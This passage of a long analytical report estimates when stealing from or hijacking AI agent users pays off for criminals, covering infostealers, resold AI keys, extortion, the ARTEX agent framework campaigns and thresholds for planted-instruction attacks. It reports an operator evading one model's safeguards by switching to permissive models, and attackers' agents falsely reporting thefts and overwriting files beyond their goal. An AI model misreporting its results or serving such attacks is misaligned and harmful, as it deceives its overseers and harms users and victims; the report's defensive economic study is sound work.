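The result depends on the generous assumptions that no other trader sells into the rise, that every agent acts before he does, and that owners let their agents buy obscure assets without asking. If other traders notice the jump and sell first, he could lose money. The calculation also leaves out the work of writing news that would convince a careful agent, which would look for a second source.

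This appeals to the attacker because his profit comes from an ordinary sale. No bank transfer links him to the victims, so when they complain, a bank has no payment to reverse. An exchange might still notice the pattern and freeze his account, particularly if he does it twice.

### Payments that are hard to reverse

Criminals have two well-established ways around the mule problem, and neither needs an agent. One is extortion, where the victim sends the money herself, usually in cryptocurrency. The other is to steal cryptocurrency directly. The thief can move it to his own wallet, and no bank can reverse the transfer. He may still have trouble exchanging it for ordinary money, but he doesn't have to find somebody willing to take the loss.

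Criminals who buy access to infected devices can steal large amounts. SocksEscort sold access to infected home routers so that criminals could hide their location. According to the US Department of Justice, criminals who used the service defrauded a cryptocurrency exchange customer in New York of $1 million and a manufacturer in Pennsylvania of $700,000.

An agent makes stealing cryptocurrency easier only if it can reach a wallet. Infostealers have long copied wallet files from infected computers, so an agent on the same computer usually makes little difference. It might make theft easier if its owner has given it access to a wallet she used to keep offline, or if she lets it make transfers and an attacker can steer it from outside. Ruth has no cryptocurrency, so this risk doesn't apply to her.

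Agents probably help extortionists more, because they gather sensitive material in one place. Mitchell describes two of the cases in Google's September report. In one, attackers stole drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare organisation and threatened to publish them unless it paid. In the other, they stole source code, prompts, model scripts and secrets from a company that makes AI media tools, and tried to extort it. Some of this material exists only because the companies build or use AI, so thieves have something new to hold to ransom. Mitchell doesn't report whether either company paid.

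Someone like Ruth is harder to extort. A thief with her agent's notes would have to find something embarrassing, work out whom it would hurt and write to her, for a sum a piano teacher could pay. If that takes him two hours and one victim in twenty pays $300, he earns $7.50 an hour on average, so he would do better to spend the time on a company.

### Which routes agents widen

| Route | Does it need a mule? | What agents add | Evidence that thieves earn money |
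|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers from bank accounts | Usually | More logins, which thieves already have in excess | Strong, from before agents |
| Reselling AI access | No | More keys to steal, and probably more buyers | Strong that people sell it and victims pay for it, weak on thieves' income |
| Extortion | No | More sensitive material in one place | Strong in general, attempts only in the two AI cases |
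| Stealing cryptocurrency | No | Little, unless the agent can use a wallet | Strong, mostly without agents |
| Payments by a hijacked agent | Often a shop that acts as one | Purchases that look genuine | Attempts only |
| Misleading trading agents | No | A new group of buyers to fool | None beyond calculation |

Among the ways to make money from stolen access, agents most clearly expand the resale of AI access, which already has storefronts and customers. How much this adds to the average gain per compromise depends on how many compromised computers hold a key worth reselling. The batch of free logs that Okta analysed contained one working AI key for every 245 computers. Suppose nine keys in ten yield $500 of use before somebody cancels them, and the tenth belongs to a company with no spending limit and yields $20,000. The average key then yields $2,450 of use, which sells for $245 at 90%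 off, or $1 per compromised computer.

That would double the $1 that the average infected computer brought in when only one log in five sold. But most of the extra dollar comes from one computer in 2,450, and a later buyer may find that key instead of the operator. If ten times as many computers held a key, as they might if people ran their own agents on paid AI services, the gain would be $10. New keys from people like Ruth would probably have lower limits than a company's, though, and ten times as many keys at $500 each would add about $2.

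## Whether attackers' own AI tools make more victims worth attacking

In the earlier extortion example, a thief who went through Ruth's notes by hand earned about $7.50 an hour, so she was not worth his time. But criminals have AI tools too, and a model can read a stolen folder for a few cents. If labour costs have kept thieves away from people like Ruth, cheap models could make many more of them worth attacking.

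### What the wrong victims cost

Herley, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats the choice of victims as a sorting problem, like a medical test that has to separate the sick from the healthy. A person is viable if attacking them brings in money. Anyone else the criminal attacks is a false positive, and he loses whatever he put into the attack. Even a rich person isn't viable if a thief who steals their bank password can't move the money irreversibly.

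Victim density, d, is the share of people who are viable. If each viable person brings a net gain of G and each failure costs C, attacking everyone pays only if

d > C/(G + C)

At a density of 1%, attacking everyone is profitable only if the gain is more than 99 times the cost. Spam usually meets this condition because C is almost zero. An attack that takes labour usually doesn't, so the attacker has to choose targets. A person is worth attacking only if the chance that they are viable exceeds the same fraction, C/(G + C), which is called the targeting threshold.

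Herley uses this to explain the Nigerian prince emails, where most of the scammer's work is answering replies. In one online collection, 51% of the emails named Nigeria and 34% named another West African country, although the writers could have claimed to be from anywhere. Herley thinks the absurd story saves the scammer work, because people who would eventually become suspicious ignore the email from the start. A more plausible story would bring more replies and more victims, but less profit.

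### Why thin crowds are safe

Suppose a thief has logs from 100,000 people. Reading one person's files and trying to get money from her takes $10 worth of his time, and a viable victim yields $100, so G is $90 and the targeting threshold is 10%. He can't see who is viable, but he has hints, such as the country and the accounts in the log. Given one viable person and one who isn't, he can tell which is which nine times out of ten. He ranks everybody, works down the list and stops when the next person is no longer worth $10. His expected profit is

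N × (d·t·G − (1 − d)·f·C)

where N is the number of people, t is the share of viable people he attacks and f is the share of the others he attacks. Herley calculated t and f for the first two rows below. The dollar amounts are invented, and the third row extends his model to a lower density.

| Victim density | Viable people | People attacked | Victims who pay | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 24,560 | 8,180 | $572,400 |
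| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 1,627 | 340 | $17,730 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 27 | 4 or 5 | $180 |

A tenfold fall in density cuts the number of victims 24-fold, and the next tenfold fall cuts it about 75-fold. In the last row, more than 95 of the 100 viable people escape because the thief would have to pay for too many failed attacks to find them.

Better sorting of targets would help an attacker, but Herley thinks the attacker would need hundreds of past victims to learn from, and can't find that many when viable victims are rare. The attacker may also run out of money. A criminal who has $10,000, spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts has a 60% chance of going broke before finding a first victim.

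In *When does Targeting make sense for an attacker?* (2013), Herley suggested that economics, more than technology, may explain why so many people escape harm. The example is one version of that explanation, and it depends heavily on the $10 figure.

### When a model reads the files

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argued in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that language models would bring the $10 down and let criminals tailor attacks to many people at once. Ransomware locks files because nearly everybody wants theirs back. Most computers probably also hold something the owner would pay more to keep private, but it is different on each computer, and nobody could afford to look for it.

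They tested this on half a million emails that 150 employees of the energy company Enron had sent and received. Models found more than 600 passwords, and over 95% of what they reported was right. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300, and just under 70% of its reports were right. The conventional tool cost $1.50 to run and the cheapest models cost $60 to $100, so the models were the better choice only if a password was worth more than 40 cents. (People email passwords much less often now than they did in 2002, so the count itself means little.)

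The models also worked in other languages. When the researchers translated a sample of the emails, the conventional tool found only 21 passwords in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin, while the models' count varied by at most 6% across ten languages. A thief can therefore use the models to sort victims whose email he can't read.

For blackmail, the researchers gave a stronger model all of one employee's emails at a time and asked it to describe the people that employee wrote to. It correctly inferred that one man was having an affair with a colleague. Processing everyone's emails this way would have cost several thousand dollars. Assuming a total of $3,000, that is $20 per employee and $3,000 for the one secret. In the extortion example, one victim in twenty paid $300, so a secret was worth $15 on average. At that rate, reading the emails would have to become 200 times cheaper for a blackmailer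 to break even. If one victim in twenty paid $60,000, he would break even already.

They then looked for flaws in 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. Running the model cost $270, and it reported 54 flaws, of which 19 were real and three were serious. That is $90 per serious flaw, and the researchers judged that the search would not be profitable. They also had to check all 54 reports by hand. If we assume for illustration that each check took an hour at $50 an hour, checking adds $2,700 and raises the cost per serious flaw to $990.

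They argue that a model's mistakes barely hurt a criminal, because if a tenth of his attempts fail, he loses only a tenth of the value. That is true when a failure takes none of his time or money. When a person has to check each result, the criminal loses time on false positives, which is the problem Herley described.

In another test, a model carried out the steps of a $500 transfer on a real bank's website for about $3. The researchers noted that the bank asks customers to confirm payments to new recipients, so a thief would also have had to get past that check. The model reduced the labour of using an account but did not make cashing out easier.

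Carlini and colleagues expected models to become cheap enough to make all this profitable, and prices have since fallen a long way. The bank test used about a million tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies charge. The criminal behind an October 2026 campaign, described below, paid roughly 2 to 4 cents per million tokens, 70 to 150 times less than in the bank test. This comparison somewhat overstates the fall in prices, because the criminal was probably using a small model and AI companies give discounts on text that a model reads repeatedly.

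Criminals have also started to sell help with sorting victims. The shop that adds AI-written descriptions to its logs sells them for as little as 25 cents each, so unless it is losing money, describing a victim costs less than that.

### The same thief with a ten-cent model

Now suppose a model does all of the thief's work for 10 cents a person instead of $10. The thief still makes $100 from each viable victim and is no better at guessing who is viable. His targeting threshold falls from 10% to 0.1%.

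| Victim density | Victims at $10 each | Profit | Victims at 10 cents each | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8,180 | $572,400 | About 10,000 | $990,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 340 | $17,730 | 985 | $92,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 or 5 | $180 | 82 | $6,350 |

The cheap model helps attackers most where victims are rare. It raises the number of victims by about a fifth when their density is one in ten, and about 18-fold when it is one in 1,000.

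Smaller victims also become profitable to attack. If one person in a hundred is viable and the thief attacks everybody, he breaks even when each viable victim yields $1,000 at the old cost of $10 per attack, or $10 at the new cost of 10 cents. A stranger reading Ruth's notes would never have made $1,000 from her, but he could make $10.

Cheap attempts also remove the risk of going broke before finding a victim. Herley's criminal with $10,000 could make 500 attempts at $20 each. At 20 cents each, he could make 50,000 and expect about 50 victims.

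Cheaper attacks also weaken the protection people get from being vulnerable to different attacks. Herley shows that if viable victims fall into 20 groups that each need a different attack, a criminal finds far fewer of them than if one attack worked on all. In the example where one person in 100 is a viable victim, splitting them up cuts the share he attacks from 34% to about 2%. If attacking each person cost 10 cents, he would attack about 70% even after the split. He would still have to develop 20 attacks, but an AI model could help by looking for flaws in programs with only a few hundred users.

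Herley argues that scammers claim to be from Nigeria because the claim puts off people who would reply but never pay, which saves the scammers work. If AI models can answer every reply with almost no human labour, scammers should stop making the claim. This prediction is an inference from Herley's argument, and researchers could test it by counting the countries named in new scam emails.

Two things could reduce the thief's gains. The first is work that a model can't do. Suppose $8 of the original $10 went on reading and $2 on a person's time to follow up and collect. If the model cuts only the reading cost a hundredfold, an attempt costs $2.08 and the threshold falls to about 2%, not 0.1%. At a density of one in 1,000, he would find about 22 victims instead of 82. He could do better by following up only on targets that looked promising, but a person would still have to collect the money.

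The other factor is competition, since the model is cheap for everyone. Cheaper tools can leave the average criminal poorer and the public worse off. Suppose one thief at first has a crowd with 1,000 viable victims to himself and makes $17,730. Then the price drops, nine others arrive, and the ten split the viable victims evenly, so only one in 1,000 of the people each thief can target is viable. Each makes $6,350, about a third of what the first thief used to make, but together they find roughly 820 victims instead of 340.

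### What criminals' agents have earned so far

The best evidence on costs comes from ARTEX, a free program that links language models to hacking tools and sets several agents to work on a goal. Its developer intended it for companies testing their own systems. He withdrew it in October 2026, after criminals used it on South Korean banks, but copies still circulate.

The security company Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, 1,608 of them still live and open to the internet (*Inside ARTEX*, 2026). Ten of the operators had left their whole database exposed, so the researchers could read the operators' instructions and the agents' messages. Antipov's *36 миллиардов токенов и три полезных сертификата. Хакеры узнали настоящую цену ИИ* (2026) relays what three of the campaigns cost and produced.

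| Campaign | Length | Spent on models | Taken | Usable | Cost per usable item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App-signing certificates | About two weeks | $700–1,500 | More than 300 | 3 | $230–500 |
| Game accounts | Five days | $180–360 | More than 190,000 logins | About 6,000 | 3–6 cents |
| Cryptocurrency | Four days | Perhaps $3–7 | Nothing | 0 | – |

The first operator had his AI agents attack ten services that sell certificates for installing iPhone apps outside Apple's store. The agents used 36 billion tokens and stole more than 300 certificates, but only about one in a hundred worked. He would have to sell each working one for several hundred dollars just to cover the cost of the models.

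The second targeted 13 sites that trade in hacked accounts for the game Honor of Kings. The researchers estimated the total of 6,000 accounts from a sample in which about 3.3% of the logins still worked. Each account is worth little, but it cost only 6 cents to get. Selling one in five for a dollar each would bring in $1,200. Of these cases, this one comes closest to the second table, because each victim is worth too little for a human thief to attack and the profit depends on getting thousands of them.

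The third operator gave his agents 292 targets and told them to move cryptocurrency to his wallet. They used 167.5 million tokens, which would have cost $3 to $7 at the first operator's rate. They also exchanged 400,791 messages and recorded 230 findings without further instruction from him (Gibson, 2026, *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks*). He earned nothing, and some of the agents mistook a positive server reply for a completed payment and reported thefts that had not happened.

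That campaign supports both sides of the argument. Each attempt cost a cent or two, so one theft of $10 would have paid for all 292. But the agents could break in and still fail to make money from it. While looking for a way into a wallet holding about $600,000, they obtained cloud keys and overwrote files belonging to a service that distributes iPhone apps. The owners restored the files, and Check Point recorded no theft.

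These ten operators may not be typical, since people who leave their databases open are probably careless about other things. A more careful criminal would check whether a payment had arrived. The figures also leave out servers and the operators' time, though the operators spent little time because they mostly just asked about progress after setting a goal.

AI companies' restrictions did not raise the attackers' costs much. Gibson reports that Check Point saw safeguards stop an operator only when he was using Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and that he then switched to more permissive Chinese models. The most common models on the ten systems were from the cheap DeepSeek Flash family.

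Other cases show agents speeding up attacks. CyberInsider describes a criminal who used several agents to build and launch a large credential theft operation in under six hours from an organisation's cloud systems, which he had already broken into. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* covers the same case. The Hacker News reported that he stole thousands of credentials.

The criminal's savings there were mostly in fixed cost, F in the profit condition. In the first section's hypothetical mass mailing, F was $2,000 and the campaign broke even at 1.43 million people. If agents cut F to $200, it would break even at 143,000, few enough that the criminal could write the mailing for the customers of one regional bank. So faster building can also make smaller groups worth attacking, even if no one in them gets individual attention.

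Google told SecurityBrief that one operation it had studied marked a shift from "passive, endpoint-focused infostealers" to agents that actively harvest data. Skilled thieves may be moving that way, but it's too early to dismiss infostealers, which still reach people like Ruth, whose tokens aren't in anyone's cloud account.

### Smaller victims, or the same ones sooner

Few of the known victims of criminals' agents are small. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) lists attacks on banks, governments, hospitals, law firms, and energy and technology companies since at least August. The thieves in the South Korean attacks took personal information on about 67,000 people. *AI Attacks Are No Longer Experimental* (Nimish, 2026) reports that a single operator got into nine Mexican government agencies in about two months, reaching tax records and patient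 files. *AI-enabled campaign targets Check Point Security Management servers* (Jones, 2026) counts at least 22 compromised organisations in another campaign, which used critical flaws in one of Check Point's own products.

Criminals attacked organisations like these long before they had agents, but one person can now do it faster and with less knowledge. The FBI says some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and that people with minimal technical skill can now run several complex attacks at once.

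Google Threat Intelligence Group similarly concluded in its November report that intruders still rely on stolen logins and unpatched systems, and that the new problem is the speed and scale at which agents can use them. The report's main new finding, summarised in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026), is a system that Google's analysts found on an exposed server. It takes newly published software fixes, works out what they repair, and writes and launches attacks on sites that have not installed them, with no human involved. Carlini and colleagues' model could not take that last step in 2025, so they checked its reports by hand.

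The system also weakens the argument that criminals avoid extra work. In the earlier example, a criminal kept an old exploit worth $8,000 because a new one cost $5,000 to develop. If an agent can write the new one for $500, he nets $11,500 and switches at once. The two-year delay that Allodi and Massacci measured, which gave slow updaters a good deal of protection, should shrink. Google's September analysis found that exploits and disclosures of flaws nearly doubled between January and August 2026, which is consistent with this, although the analysis doesn't isolate the effect of AI. Zero-day exploits, which attack flaws before the maker has fixed them, reached 22 in August, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025.

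Agents also have drawbacks for criminals. Google says the current tools give up stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to catch. According to Markovic, many AI-written exploits don't work, so they waste defenders' time without earning anyone money.

There are some signs that attackers are moving towards smaller victims. The operator of the automatic system seems to have been interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, which are not obvious sources of money. One ARTEX attack on a backup service gave the attackers a route to more than 2,250 of its customers, many of them presumably small. Gibson describes the campaigns on the exposed servers as mostly opportunistic, with agents pursuing a general goal against whatever they could reach. In each case, though, the criminals reached small victims by attacking in bulk or through a shared supplier. None of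 them had an agent read one person's files and tailor an attack to that person, which is what Carlini and colleagues expected and what would matter most to Ruth.

So far, agents have mainly let more criminals attack the same kinds of organisation faster, and have added some small victims who cost almost nothing to try. The cost of reading and sorting has fallen about as far as in the second table, but the ARTEX campaigns suggest that collecting the money has not become much easier. Unless it does, the density of viable victims stays low.

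The evidence may undercount small victims. Google's findings come partly from Mandiant's incident investigations, which organisations pay for, and the FBI also wrote its alert for organisations. A piano teacher who pays a blackmailer $200 probably tells nobody. If tailored attacks on ordinary people were becoming common, the first sign would be a rise in complaints to police and banks about extortion messages that quote the victim's own files.

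## How many users an agent needs before criminals attack it

If only one infected computer in a thousand has an agent on it, a thief may never bother to find out where the agent keeps its files. People used to explain the shortage of Mac malware in the same way, saying there were too few Macs to be worth the trouble. In 2008 a security researcher estimated how common Macs would have to be before criminals attacked them, and attacks four years later tested that estimate.

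### A prediction about Macs

In *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, Adam O'Donnell (2008) used game theory to work out how common Macs would have to become before criminals attacked them. He assumed that a criminal can attack Windows or Macs but not both, that every Windows user runs antivirus software that stops 80% of attacks, that no Mac user runs any, and that a compromised computer is worth the same whichever system it runs.

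Let f be the share of computers that run Windows. An attack on Windows succeeds on a fifth of them, and an attack on Macs succeeds on all the rest, so the two are equally good when

0.2f = 1 − f

This gives f = 5/6, so Macs make up one computer in six, or about 17%. If their share is smaller than that, the criminal earns more from attacking Windows, even though four in five of his attacks there fail.

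The threshold depends heavily on how well antivirus software works. If it stops a fraction b of attacks, Macs become the better target once their market share passes (1 − b)/(2 − b).

| Share of attacks that antivirus stops on Windows | Mac share at which criminals switch |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 93% | 6.5% |
| 99.7% | 0.3% |

Better protection on Windows makes Macs a target sooner, although nothing about the Macs has changed.

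### What happened in 2012

In April 2012, malware called Flashback infected more than 600,000 Macs, half of them in the United States, according to *Researchers Confirm Flashback Trojan Infects 600,000 Macs, Used For Click Fraud* (Greenberg, 2012). *Musings* (2012), a column in ;login:, a magazine for computing professionals, put Macs at about 11% of computers at the time. The attack came well before Macs reached the predicted 17%.

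O'Donnell told a reporter that antivirus software had become better than he had assumed. The reporter, whose article appeared on the Apple news site MacSurfer, checked this against a laboratory test from that March, in which products detected between 93.1% and 99.7% of malware. A detection rate of 93% lowers the equation's switching point to 6.5%, which Macs had passed years earlier.

The correction is reasonable, but it came after the event, and the model can fit almost any date. Using the strongest product instead of the weakest moves the switching point from 6.5% to 0.3%. A laboratory test on already collected malware may also overstate how well the software works, since criminals release new versions to get past it. Some Windows users also had no antivirus at all. If 80% of Windows users had software that stopped 93% of attacks, it would stop about 74% of attacks overall, and the switching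 point would be back up at 20%.

The share of Macs is uncertain too. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* puts it at roughly 7% worldwide and more than 10% in the United States. TUAW's *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf*, written before Flashback, quotes a count of visits to popular websites that gave Macs a share of 11.7% to 17.6% in the US, Canada and several European countries. By that measure, Macs in some countries had already reached the original threshold in early 2011. By then, criminals were selling Mac users fake antivirus software that stole some buyers' card details.

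Other things had changed besides market share. Flashback infected Macs through a flaw in Java, a widely used software platform. Apple left the flaw open for 48 days after Oracle, Java's maker, had fixed it for other systems, so criminals had a long time to exploit a known weakness. Securelist, the antivirus company Kaspersky's research site, called market share an easy answer but not the only one, though it noted that Mac attacks picked up as Apple passed 5% of the world market. A lack of flaws had not kept criminals away earlier, since researchers had been finding usable ones in Macs since at least 2007.

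The criminals behind the Mac malware Flashback may not have made any money from it. Flashback replaced the advertisements people clicked on so that the criminals would collect the fee. MacRumors' *Security Firm Symantec Analyzes the Profitability of the OSX.Flashback Botnet* (2012) reports that this earned them $14,000 in three weeks. They appear never to have received the money, because they couldn't pass the advertising companies' checks. According to Dark Reading, the part of the malware that earned money reached only about 10,000 of the infected Macs, so the $14,000 comes to $1.40 per working infection. An attack that passes the threshold could be profitable, but only if the criminals can collect the money.

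### Why a thief can attack an agent and its computer together

The 2008 model assumes that a criminal must choose between attacking Windows and attacking Macs, because each needs its own program and his time is limited. In the model, this protects Macs as long as Windows runs on more than 83% of computers.

Agents don't compete with Windows in that way, since Ruth's agent runs on her laptop alongside everything else she uses. An infostealer on the laptop can take both her passwords and her agent's files. Because the infostealer's operator doesn't have to give up any passwords to get the agent's files, the size of the password business no longer protects her. The files are worth stealing if they bring in more than they cost to collect.

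O'Donnell acknowledged that his model left out the cost of switching, such as the time it takes to learn to write malware for another system. For agents, that extra cost is most of the calculation. Let F be what it costs to add agents to an attack, N the number of computers or visits the attack reaches, s the chance that it works on an agent, and v what each success brings in. The attack pays when the share of users who have the agent is above

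F/(N·s·v)

This share is the adoption threshold. Here it is for two invented campaigns.

| | Adding an agent's folder to existing malware | A separate campaign of planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost (F) | $500 | $20,000 |
| Reach (N) | 100,000 infected computers | 1,000,000 visits to a page |
| Chance of success on an agent (s) | 100%, since the malware is already in | 0.2% |
| Gain per success (v) | $2 | $50 |
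| Adoption threshold | 0.25% | 20% |

The infostealer operator gets his $500 back if 250 of his 100,000 victims, or 0.25%, have the agent. The second criminal would make $100,000 if every visitor were an agent, so he needs agents to make up 20% of the visitors to break even. His threshold is 80 times higher even though each success is worth 25 times as much to him.

The $2 premium is the least reliable figure in the first column. Buyers may pay no premium for a log that contains an agent's files. If sellers charged only 10 cents more for Ruth's two connected services, the threshold would rise to 5%. But $500 is a high estimate for the cost of adding one line to a list. If that cost were $50 and the premium 10 cents, the threshold would be 0.5%.

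In the second column, the threshold would fall from 20% to 2% if the success rate rose tenfold or if the same money bought ten million visits. The threshold is the share of visits made by agents, which can be much higher than the share of people who have an agent. If everybody visits a page once, and each person with an agent also sends it there ten times, agents make a fifth of the visits when only 2.5% of people have one. Agents that check the same pages every morning could therefore become worth attacking while few people use them.

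The second criminal still has to choose between targets, as in the old model. He could use his $20,000 and his skills for something else. If that would earn him a profit of $5,000, the injection campaign has to earn at least as much, which raises his threshold to 25%. The infostealer operator gives up almost nothing by adding a folder, so he can ignore the alternatives.

### How many people use agents

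Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work, has the clearest public record of growth. The February and mid-July figures come from 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*, a report on a Chinese financial news site. The March figure comes from Fortune (2026) and the June figure from OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). The August figure comes from 虎嗅网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) and the September figure from IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026).

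| 2026 | What the figure covers | Weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| February | Codex | Under 1 million |
| Early March | Codex | 1.6 million |
| Early June | Codex | 5 million |
| Mid-July | Codex and ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks | 8 million |
| Late August | Codex, probably with ChatGPT Work | 20 million |
| Late September | Codex and ChatGPT Work | Over 35 million |

OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in total by then, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), so about 3% of them used one of these agents. If a criminal's victims resemble OpenAI's customers, the operator with 100,000 infected computers would find the agent on about 2,900 of them and take in $5,800 after spending $500. The second criminal would get about 58 hijacks, worth $2,900 in total, and lose $17,100.

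On the same scale, Codex passed 0.25%, or 3 million users, between March and June. To reach 20%, it would need 240 million, about seven times as many as in September. At its pace between mid-July and late September, that would take until early January 2027. But part of the July jump was a one-time boost from OpenAI moving Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app, which many people already had. Anthropic's rival, Claude Code, grew very quickly in the spring, but by August its growth had slowed to 5.2% over four weeks. 虎嗅网 thinks Claude Code had already won over most of the developers who were easy to persuade.

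Counting agent users as a share of OpenAI's customers overstates how common they are among people online, because many of those people don't use ChatGPT. It also leaves out agents from other companies. Data from infected computers is a better measure for an infostealer operator. In the batch of free logs that Okta analysed, 0.4% of the infected computers had login cookies for Cursor, a coding assistant, and 6.9% had them for Anthropic's services. Cursor is already above the 0.25% threshold, though its share is based on only 26 computers.

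Surveys give higher numbers. In one by the accounting firm EY, reported in AI Magazine (2026), 16% of respondents worldwide said they had used AI that acts without human intervention in the previous six months, and nearly one in ten had bought something through an agent. If the 16% were right, the injection campaign would be close to breaking even. But respondents may have counted any automatic feature as this kind of AI, and 84% of them had used AI in some form, which suggests that the survey defined AI broadly or sampled people who were unusually keen on it. Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that about a quarter of US adults used chatbots every day. This is a rough ceiling on agent use in the United States, since most chatbot use doesn't involve an agent.

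A criminal can also plant his text on sites where agent use is above average. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) studied hundreds of millions of interactions with Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI agent, and found that adoption differed greatly between groups of users. Agents might make up a fifth of the visitors to a page for programmers long before they do on a recipe site. But the programmers' page would get fewer visits. If it gets 100,000 instead of a million, then even if every visitor were an agent, he would make only $10,000, half of what he spent.

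Programmers' pages may not keep that advantage. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex by researchers at OpenAI and several universities, found that the number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. In June, about a fifth of Codex users were office workers who were not software developers. As agents spread to people like Ruth, criminals will have a reason to plant instructions on the pages everybody reads.

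All these figures are for an agent that stays in use. OpenAI began retiring its Atlas browser in July. A criminal who had spent $20,000 learning to steer Atlas would have lost most of that investment, while one who had only added its folder to a list would have lost almost nothing.

### Which products criminals went after first

Research so far suggests that criminals have not started with the most popular agents and worked down, as we would expect if the number of users decided the order of attacks.

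The malware that stole OpenClaw's files in February, in the first documented theft, had no rule for OpenClaw. In that case F is zero, and so is the adoption threshold. Using an obscure agent does not protect Ruth from this kind of malware if the agent stores its keys in files with obvious names.

Infostealers later added dedicated rules for collecting agents' files, mostly those of coding assistants. Few people outside programming have heard of Cline, Continue or OpenCode, three of the products Rubín named. He did not name Codex, which had millions of users by June, but some infostealers may well collect its files too.

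This is roughly what we would expect if the threshold is very low. Once nearly every agent has enough users to be worth attacking, popularity no longer determines which ones are attacked, and the operator starts with whatever is easy to collect and valuable per user. A developer's assistant can hold keys to an employer's systems, which makes v larger than the $2 in the example. If a developer's files bring in $20, the operator needs 25 victims in 100,000.

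But there are other explanations. Malware authors copy one another, and they may have started with the tools they use themselves. The dates also show when security companies noticed a rule, which could be months after criminals added it.

The higher threshold for planted instructions is consistent with what people have put on the web, where 13 of 15,387 injections tried to extract data. But low adoption may not explain why there were so few. Thieves might have stayed away even if every visitor had an agent, because models seldom follow planted instructions or because older methods are still profitable. If theft attempts stay at about a dozen after agents become common on ordinary websites, the number of users was not what held criminals back.

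### When the target is the platform

Someone who breaks into the company or the model behind an agent could reach all its users at once. Nagaraj and Lee present a theorem for how many agents make such an attack worthwhile.

In this model, an attacker chooses between breaking into a component that K agents share and attacking one ordinary victim. Breaking into the shared component costs H, carries an expected punishment P, and does damage D to each agent. Attacking the ordinary victim costs h, does damage d, and carries negligible punishment. The attacker values each dollar of damage at w. For a thief, w is the share of that dollar he can keep, and for someone who wants to cause harm, it may be a dollar or more.

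He prefers the shared part when

w·D·K − H − P > w·d − h

which means that K has to be larger than

(H + P − h + w·d)/(w·D)

The number of agents appears only on the left side of the first line, so with enough users, the company becomes the better target no matter how well it defends itself.

The formula accounts for how well defended the shared part is, and how risky it is to attack, through H and P. Raising either one raises the threshold. In the next table, which uses invented figures, breaking into the shared part costs $5 million and does $10 of damage to each agent's owner. The ordinary victim is a company that costs $20,000 to attack and would suffer $500,000 of damage.

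| Attacker | Value of each dollar of damage to him (w) | Expected punishment (P) | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | 10 cents | $15 million | 20 million |
| Thief, with twice the punishment | 10 cents | $30 million | 35 million |
| Hostile state | $1 | None | 550,000 |

The state needs about a fortieth as many agents as the thief, because it doesn't have to turn damage into money and doesn't fear arrest. So a platform can be worth sabotaging long before it is worth robbing. AI tools that halve the cost of breaking in would lower the state's threshold by nearly half, to about 300,000 agents. The thief's would fall by a smaller proportion, to 17.5 million, because most of his cost is the risk of punishment.

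In the same model, the attacker also puts more effort into a more valuable target. Until an attack is certain, doubling the number of agents doubles both the chance of an attack and the damage if it succeeds, so the expected damage rises fourfold. By contrast, an accident that reaches every agent, such as a faulty update, is no more likely on a popular platform than on a small one.

### Testing the theorem's assumptions

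The theorem assumes that the attacker's gain rises linearly with the number of agents. For theft, this contradicts Nagaraj and Lee's assumption elsewhere that the thief's takings level off as the damage grows.

If the thief in the table could never move more than $15 million, however much damage he did, no number of users would make the attack worthwhile, because his costs are $20 million. If he still got $1 million from a million agents, but four times as many agents only doubled his takings, he would need about 400 million agents to cover his costs instead of 20 million. A saboteur has no such limit, because he doesn't have to collect anything. The theorem is therefore more convincing for states and saboteurs than for the profit-seeking criminals in the rest of these calculations, unless those criminals can get one large ransom from the platform's owner.

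It also assumes that the attack reaches every agent. A real attack might affect only the people who installed a bad update before the company withdrew it, or only those whose agents obeyed the attacker's instruction. If 5% of agents are affected, every threshold in the table rises twentyfold. The state then needs 11 million agents, which is fewer than the number of people who now use Codex and ChatGPT Work.

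The theorem holds defences fixed, but they probably improve as a platform grows. A company with 100 million users can afford more security staff than one with a million, and police will care more about an attack on it. If each extra user adds 50 cents to the thief's costs, his threshold doubles to 40 million users. If each adds a dollar or more, no number of users makes the attack profitable. Nagaraj and Lee similarly conclude that regulators can raise the threshold by making the shared provider harder to attack and attackers easier to identify.

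Poisoned packages show that the basic mechanism works on a smaller scale. But the gangs behind them have attacked shared software that volunteers or small teams often maintain, where H and P are low.

### What a clean record can tell us

More data on past crime would not help predict a large attack by a state, because thieves commit most of the crimes and mostly avoid the shared platform.

Nagaraj and Lee also prove that if the chance of a catastrophic attack is at least as large as the share of worst years a regulator looks at, the average loss in those years equals the loss from the catastrophe, and ordinary theft has no effect on it. The proof is correct, but it takes the chance as given. In the earlier example, the platform fell in one year out of fifty, so the average loss over the worst 2% of years was the full $10 billion. If it falls in one year out of a thousand, and thieves still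 take $100 million in each of the others, that average drops to about $600 million. The result therefore depends heavily on the chance of an attack, which nobody knows.

A record with no attacks puts only a loose upper limit on the yearly chance of one. If that chance were 26%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no attacks in ten years. So a decade without an attack can't rule out a yearly risk of one in four, let alone one in fifty.

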